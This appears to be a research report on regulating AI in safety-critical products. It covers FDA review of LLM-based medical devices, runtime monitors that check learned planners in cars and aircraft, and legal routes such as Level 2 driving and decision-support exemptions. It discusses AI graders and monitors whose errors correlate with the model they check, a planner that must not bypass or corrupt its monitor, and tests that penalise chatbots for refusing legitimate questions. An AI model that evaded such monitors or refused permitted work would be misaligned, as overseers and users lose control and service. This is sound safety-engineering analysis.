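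The same input can also produce different outputs, sometimes by design. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 5% of the time, a tester who asks the question once has a 95% chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester must ask about 59 times, and those attempts cover only one wording of one question.

Variable output also makes it harder to define a device's intended use, on which the rest of the review depends. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool meant to summarise a conversation between a doctor and a patient goes beyond summarising if it includes a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. Another example is an app that looks up whether a herb is known to interact with a drug. The FDA generally does not require review of such apps because they pose little risk. A generative version with the same stated purpose might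 suggest a different herb and drug, which would be treatment advice.

Many manufacturers would also build on another company's general model, known as a foundation model. According to the paper, the FDA had not authorised any AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that continues to learn after release. A device that used an unlocked model from a supplier would have raised further new questions in review.

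### UpDoc's two services

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it consists of a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application made up of a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. In the portal, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient types, chats or speaks to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The cloud application then computes the next dose from the clinician's settings.

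Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin a day and tells the app that her glucose was 160 before breakfast. The Conversation Service would probably turn her sentence into a number, 160 milligrams per decilitre, and a label, "fasting". The Clinical Service would combine this with her other recent readings, find that she was above a target range of 80 to 130, and apply the clinician's rule, which might add two units. The app cannot change a dose by more than 20%, or four units in her case, unless the clinician has set a different limit.

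According to the FDA summary, UpDoc does not interpret symptoms. If the patient reports one that her treatment plan does not list, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention, whereas a general chatbot would try to work out what the symptom meant.

Neither FDA document names a language model, but on 25 June 2026 UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, links the announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) was less certain, because UpDoc could have meant a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published. It also cites a 2024 press report that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but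 that report does not establish which models, if any, are in the version the FDA reviewed.

The FDA's 2024 paper defined a generative device as one in which generative models are "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's main output is an insulin dose, and nothing in the public documents suggests that a language model calculates it. So even if UpDoc uses language models, the FDA could still have authorised no generative device. Someone who regards conversation as part of the app's functionality could reasonably disagree and call UpDoc generative.

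Dividing the app in this way moves the risk from the calculation to the data. Innolitics points out that if the dosing software is deterministic (the same inputs always give the same dose), the main question about the language model is whether it extracts the right facts. If a patient says "seventy" and the app records 170, the Clinical Service may apply the rule correctly to the wrong number and raise a dose it should have lowered. The 20% limit would reduce the harm without revealing the mistake. The app's maker tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but the FDA's summaries give no error rate for the Conversation Service. It did no clinical testing for the submission.

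UpDoc's change control plan keeps the division in place, because every change must preserve the deterministic dosing logic. Readings that arrive by a new route must exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand. The plan still allows substantial additions, such as carbohydrate counting before meals, so the requirement restricts the type of dosing software more than its functions. The company may also add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. The plan does not list replacing the language model, so the company would have to assess whether that needed a new submission.

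### Why it helped to resemble an older calculator

The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) process 85 days after receiving the submission. Its predicate was d-Nav, an app that also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients enter their readings in d-Nav with a keypad or transfer them from a glucose meter. The FDA classifies both products under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function, which it also uses for drug dose calculators.

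The two apps had the same intended use, so the FDA had to decide whether UpDoc's different technology raised different questions of safety and effectiveness. UpDoc's summary describes voice and chat as new ways to enter data, and the FDA accepted that they raised no such questions.

A device whose language model chose the dose itself would have been much harder to get through review. The FDA wrote in the 2024 paper that a generative device would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness than a predicate with the same intended use but no generative AI. Such differences would rule out a 510(k) clearance based on that predicate. The developer would probably have needed a De Novo request or premarket approval, with more evidence of its own. The equivalence test therefore gives developers a reason to keep the generative part away from the decision, even though no rule requires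 a modular design.

UpDoc may have divided its app for reasons other than satisfying the FDA. The product grew out of a Stanford trial of voice-based insulin management that began in 2021, and the company's patents describe an algorithm that sets doses while a language model handles the conversation. There were also other reasons to leave the treatment plan to clinicians, such as state laws on the practice of medicine, which are part of why McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool.

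Consultants' advice is clearer evidence of regulatory pressure. Innolitics tells developers who want to avoid a De Novo request to convert conversation into structured fields and apply deterministic clinical logic to those fields. It also advertises a "modular strategy" it designed for the medical imaging company Neosoma, in which it isolated a new neural network for FDA review and obtained clearance in three months. This is marketing, but it shows that consultants sell modularity as a way to speed up review.

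### One model, many findings

Radiology has taken a different approach. In 2026, the FDA cleared CT software from Aidoc in which a single model covers many findings. In November 2026, a2z-Drafter received certification in the European Union for 182 findings. These products are examples of evaluation by function because each finding has its own criteria.

For each finding, testers need scans that show it, scans that do not, and a trustworthy reference answer, usually from radiologists. They can then measure how often the model detects the finding and how often it raises a false alarm. Rare findings are the hardest to test. If a condition appears in one scan in 2,000, testers would need about 200,000 ordinary scans to find 100 examples, so they usually have to seek out positive cases.

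Good results on every finding can still add up to a poor report. Suppose that a model checks for 182 findings and, for each one, correctly gives the all-clear on 99% of the scans that do not contain it. If the errors are independent, a scan of a healthy patient will produce an average of 1.8 false findings, and the proportion of healthy scans with none at all is only

0.99¹⁸² ≈ 16%.

If errors were independent, the model would have to be right 99.94% of the time on each possible finding for 90% of healthy scans to have no false findings. In practice, errors will often occur together, which changes the figure, but the assessor still needs a criterion for the whole report as well as for each finding.

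A shared network also lacks the main advantage of UpDoc's design, which is easier retesting after a change. Retraining the model to improve one finding could affect the other 181, so the developer has to test them all again. UpDoc can change how patients enter data and then check that the dosing software still receives the same values.

Evaluation by function works best with a fixed list, but a drafted report can include statements outside any list, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a recommendation for follow-up. At the 2024 meeting, Aldo Badano of the FDA described one way to extend the method to free text. His laboratory was developing a program that checks a generated radiology report against a series of yes-or-no questions and calculates a rate for each type of error. The questions serve as the fixed list, so the program can find only the errors they cover.

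The FDA has also given Breakthrough designations to generative products, including tools that draft reports. MedTech Dive lists Aidoc, Modella AI and a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners among the recipients. A Breakthrough designation gives a manufacturer priority review and more contact with FDA staff for a device that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of a serious condition. The device must still go through one of the usual routes before the manufacturer can sell it. A designation is therefore evidence that the FDA considers a product promising, not that the product has met the legal standard for clearance.

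### The FDA's proposal to test the whole device

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a way of reviewing generative AI devices that resembles how doctors are assessed. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the paper accepts that methods for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative devices.

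The proposal begins with a grid that rates each generative function by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. The activity scale runs from providing information without directing the user to do anything, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. In the FDA's examples, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while telling a patient how to adjust her insulin carries a lot, even though both are only advice. A device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

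Developers could not lower a rating with a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor". A device might receive a higher rating if it is meant for patients rather than clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also judge a chatbot on realistic conversations, because a chatbot that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do.

The grid does not settle how the FDA would treat a design like UpDoc's. Insulin advice rates high, but a developer could argue that the generative function is only data entry. Covington points out that the paper also does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

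Developers would then benchmark the device by running large numbers of test cases through it without involving patients. The paper proposes ten areas to test, from which developers would choose according to the device's use and risk. These areas include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended scope when a user tries to push the device outside it, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers to differently worded questions. The tests would also penalise excessive caution, such as refusing legitimate questions or sending every patient to the emergency department.

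Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in a clinic, so the FDA would also ask for clinical confirmation. The least demanding method is to run the device on past patients' records. Developers could also run it alongside normal care with its output hidden, have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. The most demanding method is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device. If a question has no single correct answer, the benchmark could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician.

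The FDA would test "the final user-facing device" throughout. The same model can behave differently with different instructions, filters and data sources, so neither a high score for a supplier's model nor a separate test of each component would be enough.

Badano told the committee that grading these answers by automatic comparison with a reference text can miss an error that changes one word, such as "left" for "right" or "fusion" for "effusion". Experts catch such errors but are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Another language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Under the discussion paper, one could serve as an adjudicator if it met the same standards of independence as a human expert. But Badano warned that the grader's errors could be correlated with those of the model it grades, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. Two models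 from unrelated companies may have learned the same medical mistake from the same web pages, in which case the grader would mark it as correct.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for changes in the inputs or outputs.

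The case for this trade is partly statistical. Suppose the FDA wants 95% confidence that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. By the rule used for failure-free flying hours, it would need about 30,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. A clinical study of that size would be very expensive, but a service with 1,000 conversations a day would reach that number in a month.

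However, someone has to check the conversations. If clinicians review 1% of them, or ten a day, they will need more than eight years to review 30,000. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. That would be faster, but again, the monitor might miss the same errors as the device. In the meantime, patients would be exposed to errors that a longer study might have found first.

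Comments were due by 19 October 2026, and published responses were divided. Innolitics strongly supports the trade and had proposed something similar at the 2024 meeting. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a device in one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that paying for evidence before sale can bankrupt a company before it has revenue. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it sells regulatory and engineering services to these companies, but its argument about unpredicted failures does not depend on that interest.

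FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* is more critical. It notes that the paper does not explain how to write design requirements and acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary. Without these, a manufacturer monitoring its device after sale would not know which results should make it withdraw the device. According to the post, some of the proposed controls after sale may also need new legal authority, whereas the proposals for design and testing before sale appear to fit existing processes. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates.

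Califf's remarks in 2024 support part of each position. He said that excellent results before sale should not reassure anyone about performance in real life, which is a reason to monitor. But he also said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. If that is still true, manufacturers will have to do most of the monitoring themselves. The FDA is already testing a related exchange in its TEMPO pilot. Innolitics reports that the pilot has accepted an AI therapy product from Limbic.

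Monitoring also depends on knowing when the underlying model has changed. In the voluntary file that the FDA has proposed, suppliers could commit to giving notice of updates and describe the model's architecture, training data sources and known failures in healthcare. The file would not authorise the model for any use.

### Would this weaken the pull towards separate parts?

If the FDA adopted the proposal, the developer of a single generative model would at least know what evidence to prepare. The developer could show that the device recognises emergencies, handles doses correctly and stays within its scope, and would not have to show which part of the network is responsible for each behaviour. Because each behaviour would be tested separately, the evidence would come in separate pieces, as it does for the radiology products.

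A successful De Novo request could have a larger effect than the tests. If the FDA authorised one device in which a language model made the clinical recommendation, later developers could use that device as their predicate and would have less reason to make a new product resemble an old calculator. An individual authorisation could come before the formal policy, as happened with change control plans.

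Some of the pressure would remain, however, because developers would need more evidence under the grid as a function becomes more autonomous and its errors more harmful. A developer could reduce the evidence needed by giving the language model a modest task and leaving the consequential decision to conventional software or a clinician. For devices that plan and carry out several steps, the proposed tests also check whether the device stops for human approval before an irreversible action. A developer could train one network to do this, but it is easier to demonstrate if separate software blocks the action until a person approves it.

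Testing the whole device also wouldn't make retraining a single model less disruptive, so a design like UpDoc's would keep its advantage there.

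## Can a simple certified monitor make a learned planner acceptable?

In UpDoc, fixed, conventional software determines the insulin dose. The developer of a learned planner for a car or an aircraft can't divide the work that way, because the network itself makes the safety-critical decisions, but can put a runtime monitor between the planner and the controls. The monitor checks each action the planner proposes, and a simple, verified fallback takes over if the action fails the check. This works best for hazards that engineers can express as a formula, such as driving too close to the car ahead.

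### From Simplex to planners and checkers

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, and engineers certify a simpler baseline controller in advance to keep the system within a safe region, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. A monitor tracks the system, and a switch selects which controller runs it.

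A monitor that waited for the system to break a safety limit would act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 4) metres to stop from speed v, so at 50 metres from a wall it is in the safe set at any speed up to 20 m/s.

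*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a single equation. In words:

command sent = the planner's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the fallback's command.

The planner therefore stays in control only while the fallback could still keep the system safe one step later. If the system starts in the safe set, it stays there, because at every step either the planner's command or the fallback's keeps it there. This argument doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it holds for any network, even a badly trained one.

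Engineers often can't calculate the whole safe set in advance for a complicated vehicle. Instead, the monitor can check each command with a short simulation. It predicts the state the command would lead to, simulates the fallback from there, and accepts the command only if the fallback stays within the limits and ends in a state where the vehicle can safely remain. For a car, this might mean being stopped in a safe place, and for an aeroplane, circling at a safe height.

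ASTM International adapted the idea for uncrewed aircraft in its standard F3269, first published in 2017. The standard describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft that contains "complex functions", which can include neural networks. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from Collins Aerospace, says the aim is for the FAA to accept the monitor and architecture as sufficient, so that manufacturers could then update the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. That would remove much of the re-approval burden that makes end-to-end networks hard to certify, but the presentation does not show that the FAA has agreed to it.

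According to Hobbs and colleagues, a later edition of F3269 allows filters that adjust a command instead of switching controllers. At each step, such a filter picks the safe command closest to the planner's command. In a car, it might ease off the accelerator where a Simplex switch would apply the brakes.

Car engineers use similar pairs. Automotive IQ's *What challenges does autonomous driving pose to ISO 26262 Part II?* describes a "monitor/actuator pair", which separates the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions. Borg and colleagues recommend a "safety cage" that follows the same pattern.

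### What the developer has to verify

The developer must show that the monitor detects the edge of the safe set, that the switch transfers control in time, and that the fallback then performs as the monitor's design requires. The evidence must also cover the sensors and computers these parts rely on, and the vehicle model used for prediction. If the brakes are weaker than modelled, the monitor will trigger the switch too late.

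For a hazard that the monitor fully covers, the developer does not have to prove anything about the planner's internals. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the planner changes.

They also caution that runtime assurance does not replace confidence in the planner. Suppose a planner proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to prevent harm in one of every 10,000 such cases. Harm then occurs once in 10 million hours. If the planner proposed something dangerous every hour, the same monitor and fallback would allow harm once in 10,000 hours. Engineers must also measure the monitor's failure rate in the situations where the planner goes wrong, since these may be hard for the monitor too.

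Engineers disagree about how much evidence the fallback needs. Some verify it thoroughly in advance. Others use an unverified fallback, which may be a neural network, and have the monitor check each escape manoeuvre it produces. If the fallback fails to find a new manoeuvre, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. Hobbs and colleagues write that both approaches can give formal guarantees, but the second relies more on the monitor's predictions.

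### A worked example with two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules precise enough for a monitor to check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They turned five common-sense rules, such as not hitting someone from behind, into mathematics. The rules apply to any driving software, however it works inside.

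For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car covers while braking.

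Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 441/8 − 400/16 ≈ 40.4 metres.

At 45 metres, the monitor lets the planner's command through. The planner may speed up the rear car, but only briefly, because the minimum gap grows with that car's speed. If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² while the front car holds its speed, the minimum gap exceeds the actual gap after just under 0.4 seconds, and the monitor must intervene.

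At 35 metres, the gap is too small, which could happen if another car has just cut in. RSS now requires a "proper response": the rear car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during the response time, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If the front car keeps going at 20 m/s and the rear car holds its speed during the response time, a quarter of a second of braking slows the rear car to 19 m/s. The minimum gap at that speed is just under 35 metres, so the planner can take over again. Engineers may keep the fallback in control for longer to avoid rapid switching.

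If the front car brakes at its limit when the gap is 35 metres, the rear car could hit it. The RSS proof covers cars that respond as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, which the rear car cannot do when another car has just cut in. The gap is 5.4 metres too short only because RSS allows for the rear car's planner accelerating during the response time. If the rear car were certain not to accelerate then, the minimum gap would be exactly 35 metres.

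Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says the main attraction of RSS is that it breaks safety down into concrete conditions that engineers can check, with the aim of proving that a car that meets them avoids collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the rules, including this one. However, the proof depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the minimum gap would be 45.4 metres, so the monitor would already have to intervene at 45 metres. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would raise the minimum gap to 65.4 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to help set the values, because the values determine what a driver may reasonably assume about other people.

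### Tests in the air and on the ground

The best evidence from regular service comes from a system that monitors human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and takes control if that path would come within a safety buffer of the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

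Its designers worked hard to avoid false alarms. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

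Boeing has tested a learned planner that steers an aircraft around other traffic. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained a small network in a simplified simulator and tested it on more than 10,000 random conflicts. The network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of them. In the failed cases, the two aircraft had started too close together. The researchers concluded that the failure rate was too high for the planner to work without a monitor. They demonstrated the planner on a full-size Cessna 208 in Washington State in 2021, but left the analysis of the flight data to a separate paper.

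*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. A monitor predicts both routes and the other aircraft's path, assesses whether the aircraft would stay far enough apart, and selects a route. Collins tested this arrangement with a deliberately defective network and with a moving storm cell. Separately, mathematical verification of Boeing's network found that it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor is meant to catch this kind of fault, but Cofer's slides do not report how often the monitor missed dangers or raised false alarms.

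The 2020 Collins presentation describes a similar demonstration on the ground. A network used camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway or runway. The monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and could order it to slow down or halt. Engineers trained the network only on morning images. When they tested it in the afternoon, it steered badly and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Slowing down gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which reduced unnecessary stops on the runway. The slides again show examples without giving rates. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of drones that also ran the safety functions independently of an unassured autopilot.

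*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) reports simulator tests of a monitor around TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network used in research. The monitor had its own lidar-based obstacle detector, which used no machine learning. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each setup ten times.

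| Setup | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, harmless obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Network and monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Network and monitor with lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. The researchers placed that obstacle where it was likely to cause a false alarm, so the figure does not predict how often false alarms would occur in ordinary driving. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with the monitor and 10.5 without it. Zero collisions in ten runs is weak evidence of safety, since a true collision rate of up to 26% would be consistent with it. The case for safety rests mainly on the proof behind the monitor, which assumes that the sensors work and the obstacles are not moving towards the car.

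Bansal and colleagues reduced the false alarms by telling the monitor where the lanes were, but the lane data came from the network the monitor was supposed to check. They argue that this is acceptable because the network's lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other, and because a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway. However, both outputs come from one jointly trained network, so the same glare or gap in the training data could affect both. If the network missed an obstacle and also misjudged the lanes, so that the obstacle appeared to be in the wrong lane, the monitor might not brake for it. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover both failing together, and that existing certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverified outputs.

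### Where a simple monitor falls short

The following-distance rule is only as reliable as the measurements of distance and speed. A monitor that takes its list of cars from the planner's own perception will not check the gap to a car that the perception has missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems detect each object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of driving data could then support a target of one death per billion hours. Like aircraft engineers, they reduce the data needed by multiplying the failure rates of two systems, which assumes that the systems fail independently.

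A conventional detector avoids some of these problems but can do less. The lidar detector that Bansal and colleagues used has been proven to find any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance, but it does not identify what it finds. The proof also does not cover obstacles moving across the car's path, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vans.

Some hazards are hard to reduce to a formula. A monitor can calculate a stopping distance, but it would have to interpret a police officer's hand signals to check whether a car has obeyed them correctly. In 2020, Cofer asked whether engineers can always define a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. If they can't, a second network may have to do the checking, as in Waymo's onboard layer, and the developer has to assure that network too. A planner can also fail without breaking any physical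 safety limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. They may therefore approve a series of individually safe commands that leave the vehicle unable to complete its mission.

There may also be no safe fallback. Automotive IQ points out that a monitor that shuts down a faulty function also removes the function, which is a serious problem for steering a moving car. Stopping in a motorway lane may be better than carrying on, but it endangers the traffic behind. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and one that is short of fuel cannot circle for long. Fallbacks for different hazards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first might avoid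 the ground by crossing the boundary. One integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

A monitor with the power to override the planner can also cause an accident. Boeing's MCAS was a conventional function rather than a monitor for a learned planner, but it shows how simple software can cause an accident by taking control because of a false sensor reading. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system does not start a recovery if it detects a failure in a system it depends on. This prevents some false recoveries but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

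### The boundary that remains

A monitor can make an opaque planner acceptable for a particular hazard if engineers can define the safe set, measure the vehicle's state independently and provide a fallback that works from every state in the set. The developer still needs evidence for the other hazards, such as tests of the whole vehicle. In the driving example, the monitor could cover the gap to the car ahead, but the developer would still have to test whether the planner gives way correctly at a junction.

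The design keeps one modular boundary, around the planner. The planner must produce output that the monitor can check, and produce it early enough for the fallback to act. For example, Boeing's planner produces a route of 20 waypoints, which a monitor can examine before the aircraft follows it. The developer must also ensure that the planner cannot bypass the monitor or corrupt its data. Inside the boundary, the planner can be a single network with no separate perception or prediction modules.

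A certified monitor reduces the advantage that modular systems have after a change. The developer can retrain the whole planner without redoing the proof for the hazards the monitor covers, provided that the vehicle, its sensors and its operating domain stay the same. The developer still has to test the new version, because retraining can change how often the monitor has to intervene and can affect hazards the monitor doesn't cover.

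More structure inside the boundary can still improve performance. Bansal and colleagues could not make TransFuser++ replan around an obstacle the monitor had found, because the network had no input for such constraints. In their separate simulation, a planner that could accept them completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. A developer could train an end-to-end network to accept the same information, which would add another defined connection at the boundary without dividing the network into modules. Developers of software agents can draw a similar boundary by checking each action before the agent carries it out.

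## Which legal classifications let an end-to-end system avoid certification?

A runtime monitor helps a developer satisfy a strict safety rule without dividing the planner, but a developer can also avoid the rule by choosing a product category it doesn't cover. Safety law classifies products by their declared use and by who is responsible for the result, so the same network can be subject to much stricter requirements under one classification than under another. The less strict classification usually requires a person to supervise the machine or make the final decision.

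### Cars with a driver in charge

SAE International divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. From Level 3 up, the software does all the driving while it is switched on. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intends people to use the system, so two cars with identical software could have different levels.

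California's rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3. A company needs a state permit to test such a car on public roads, and it must report collisions and any time the test driver takes over. In late 2020, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-driving feature it was giving to customers was a Level 2 system and would remain one, so it did not need a permit. Tesla kept the Level 2 label when version 12 replaced its hand-written driving rules with a single network. It did not need approval for this change, and customers supervised the new network as they drove.

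Federal law adds few requirements before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal standard covers how well software drives through a city. NHTSA can investigate defects after sale, and since 2021 it has required companies to report serious crashes that involve Level 2 systems.

NHTSA's longest investigation of this kind concerned Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Driver misuse apparently played a part in thirteen fatal crashes. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier because the company combined a weak system for keeping drivers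 engaged with software that they could use almost anywhere. The agency then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

NHTSA has also examined Full Self-Driving. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because the software could roll through stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation based on 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These cases concerned the car's behaviour and the driver's attention, and NHTSA did not ask Tesla to divide its network into parts.

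Other authorities have narrowed the Level 2 route. California accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and an administrative judge agreed in December 2025. In Europe, a Level 2 system needs type approval. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires the manufacturer to show that the car detects an inattentive driver and escalates its warnings. The manufacturer must also give the authority its safety analysis, pass track and road tests, and report safety problems after sale. China published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 that includes tests and driver-monitoring rules. All of these limits apply to both modular and end-to-end software, but the European and Chinese rules at least require an examiner to see how the car behaves before it goes on sale.

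### Medical software that a doctor can check

Since 2016, US law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results. It must make its recommendations to a health professional, and software that advises patients directly is still a device. The professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

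The January 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third condition, because the FDA expects a choice of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA will now use enforcement discretion, meaning that the law still applies but the agency does not intend to enforce it. In the FDA's examples, a small change can bring the software back under review.

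| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate | Change that makes it subject to FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts a problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and earlier treatment | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | It analyses the image to produce the findings |
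| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | It does so for back pain after an injury, which may be an emergency |

A developer could use the same general model for both versions of the radiology software. In the lightly regulated version, a radiologist has already looked at the scan, and that radiologist or another health professional should review and finalise the draft.

The fourth condition is easier to meet with a program that matches a patient's records to a published guideline than with an opaque network. The developer should describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, and the doctor should be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. However, the developer normally decides whether its product meets the conditions, so an FDA reviewer may never see the explanation.

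The Epic Sepsis Model, a conventional statistical model rather than an end-to-end network, illustrates the risk. Hundreds of US hospitals used it without FDA clearance to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that, at the alert threshold they tested, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis in their hospital. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA stated that software that raises a sepsis alarm is a device. The 2026 version keeps the underlying rule, which excludes critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation.

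### Wellness products

A product can also avoid review if it claims only to support a healthy lifestyle. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) states that the agency does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices. If they are, it will not enforce its rules on registration, premarket review, labelling, manufacturing quality or injury reporting. The product must not pierce the skin, be an implant, or use a technology that could endanger people unless specific controls are applied. The FDA says that a product covered by the policy has not thereby been shown to be safe or effective.

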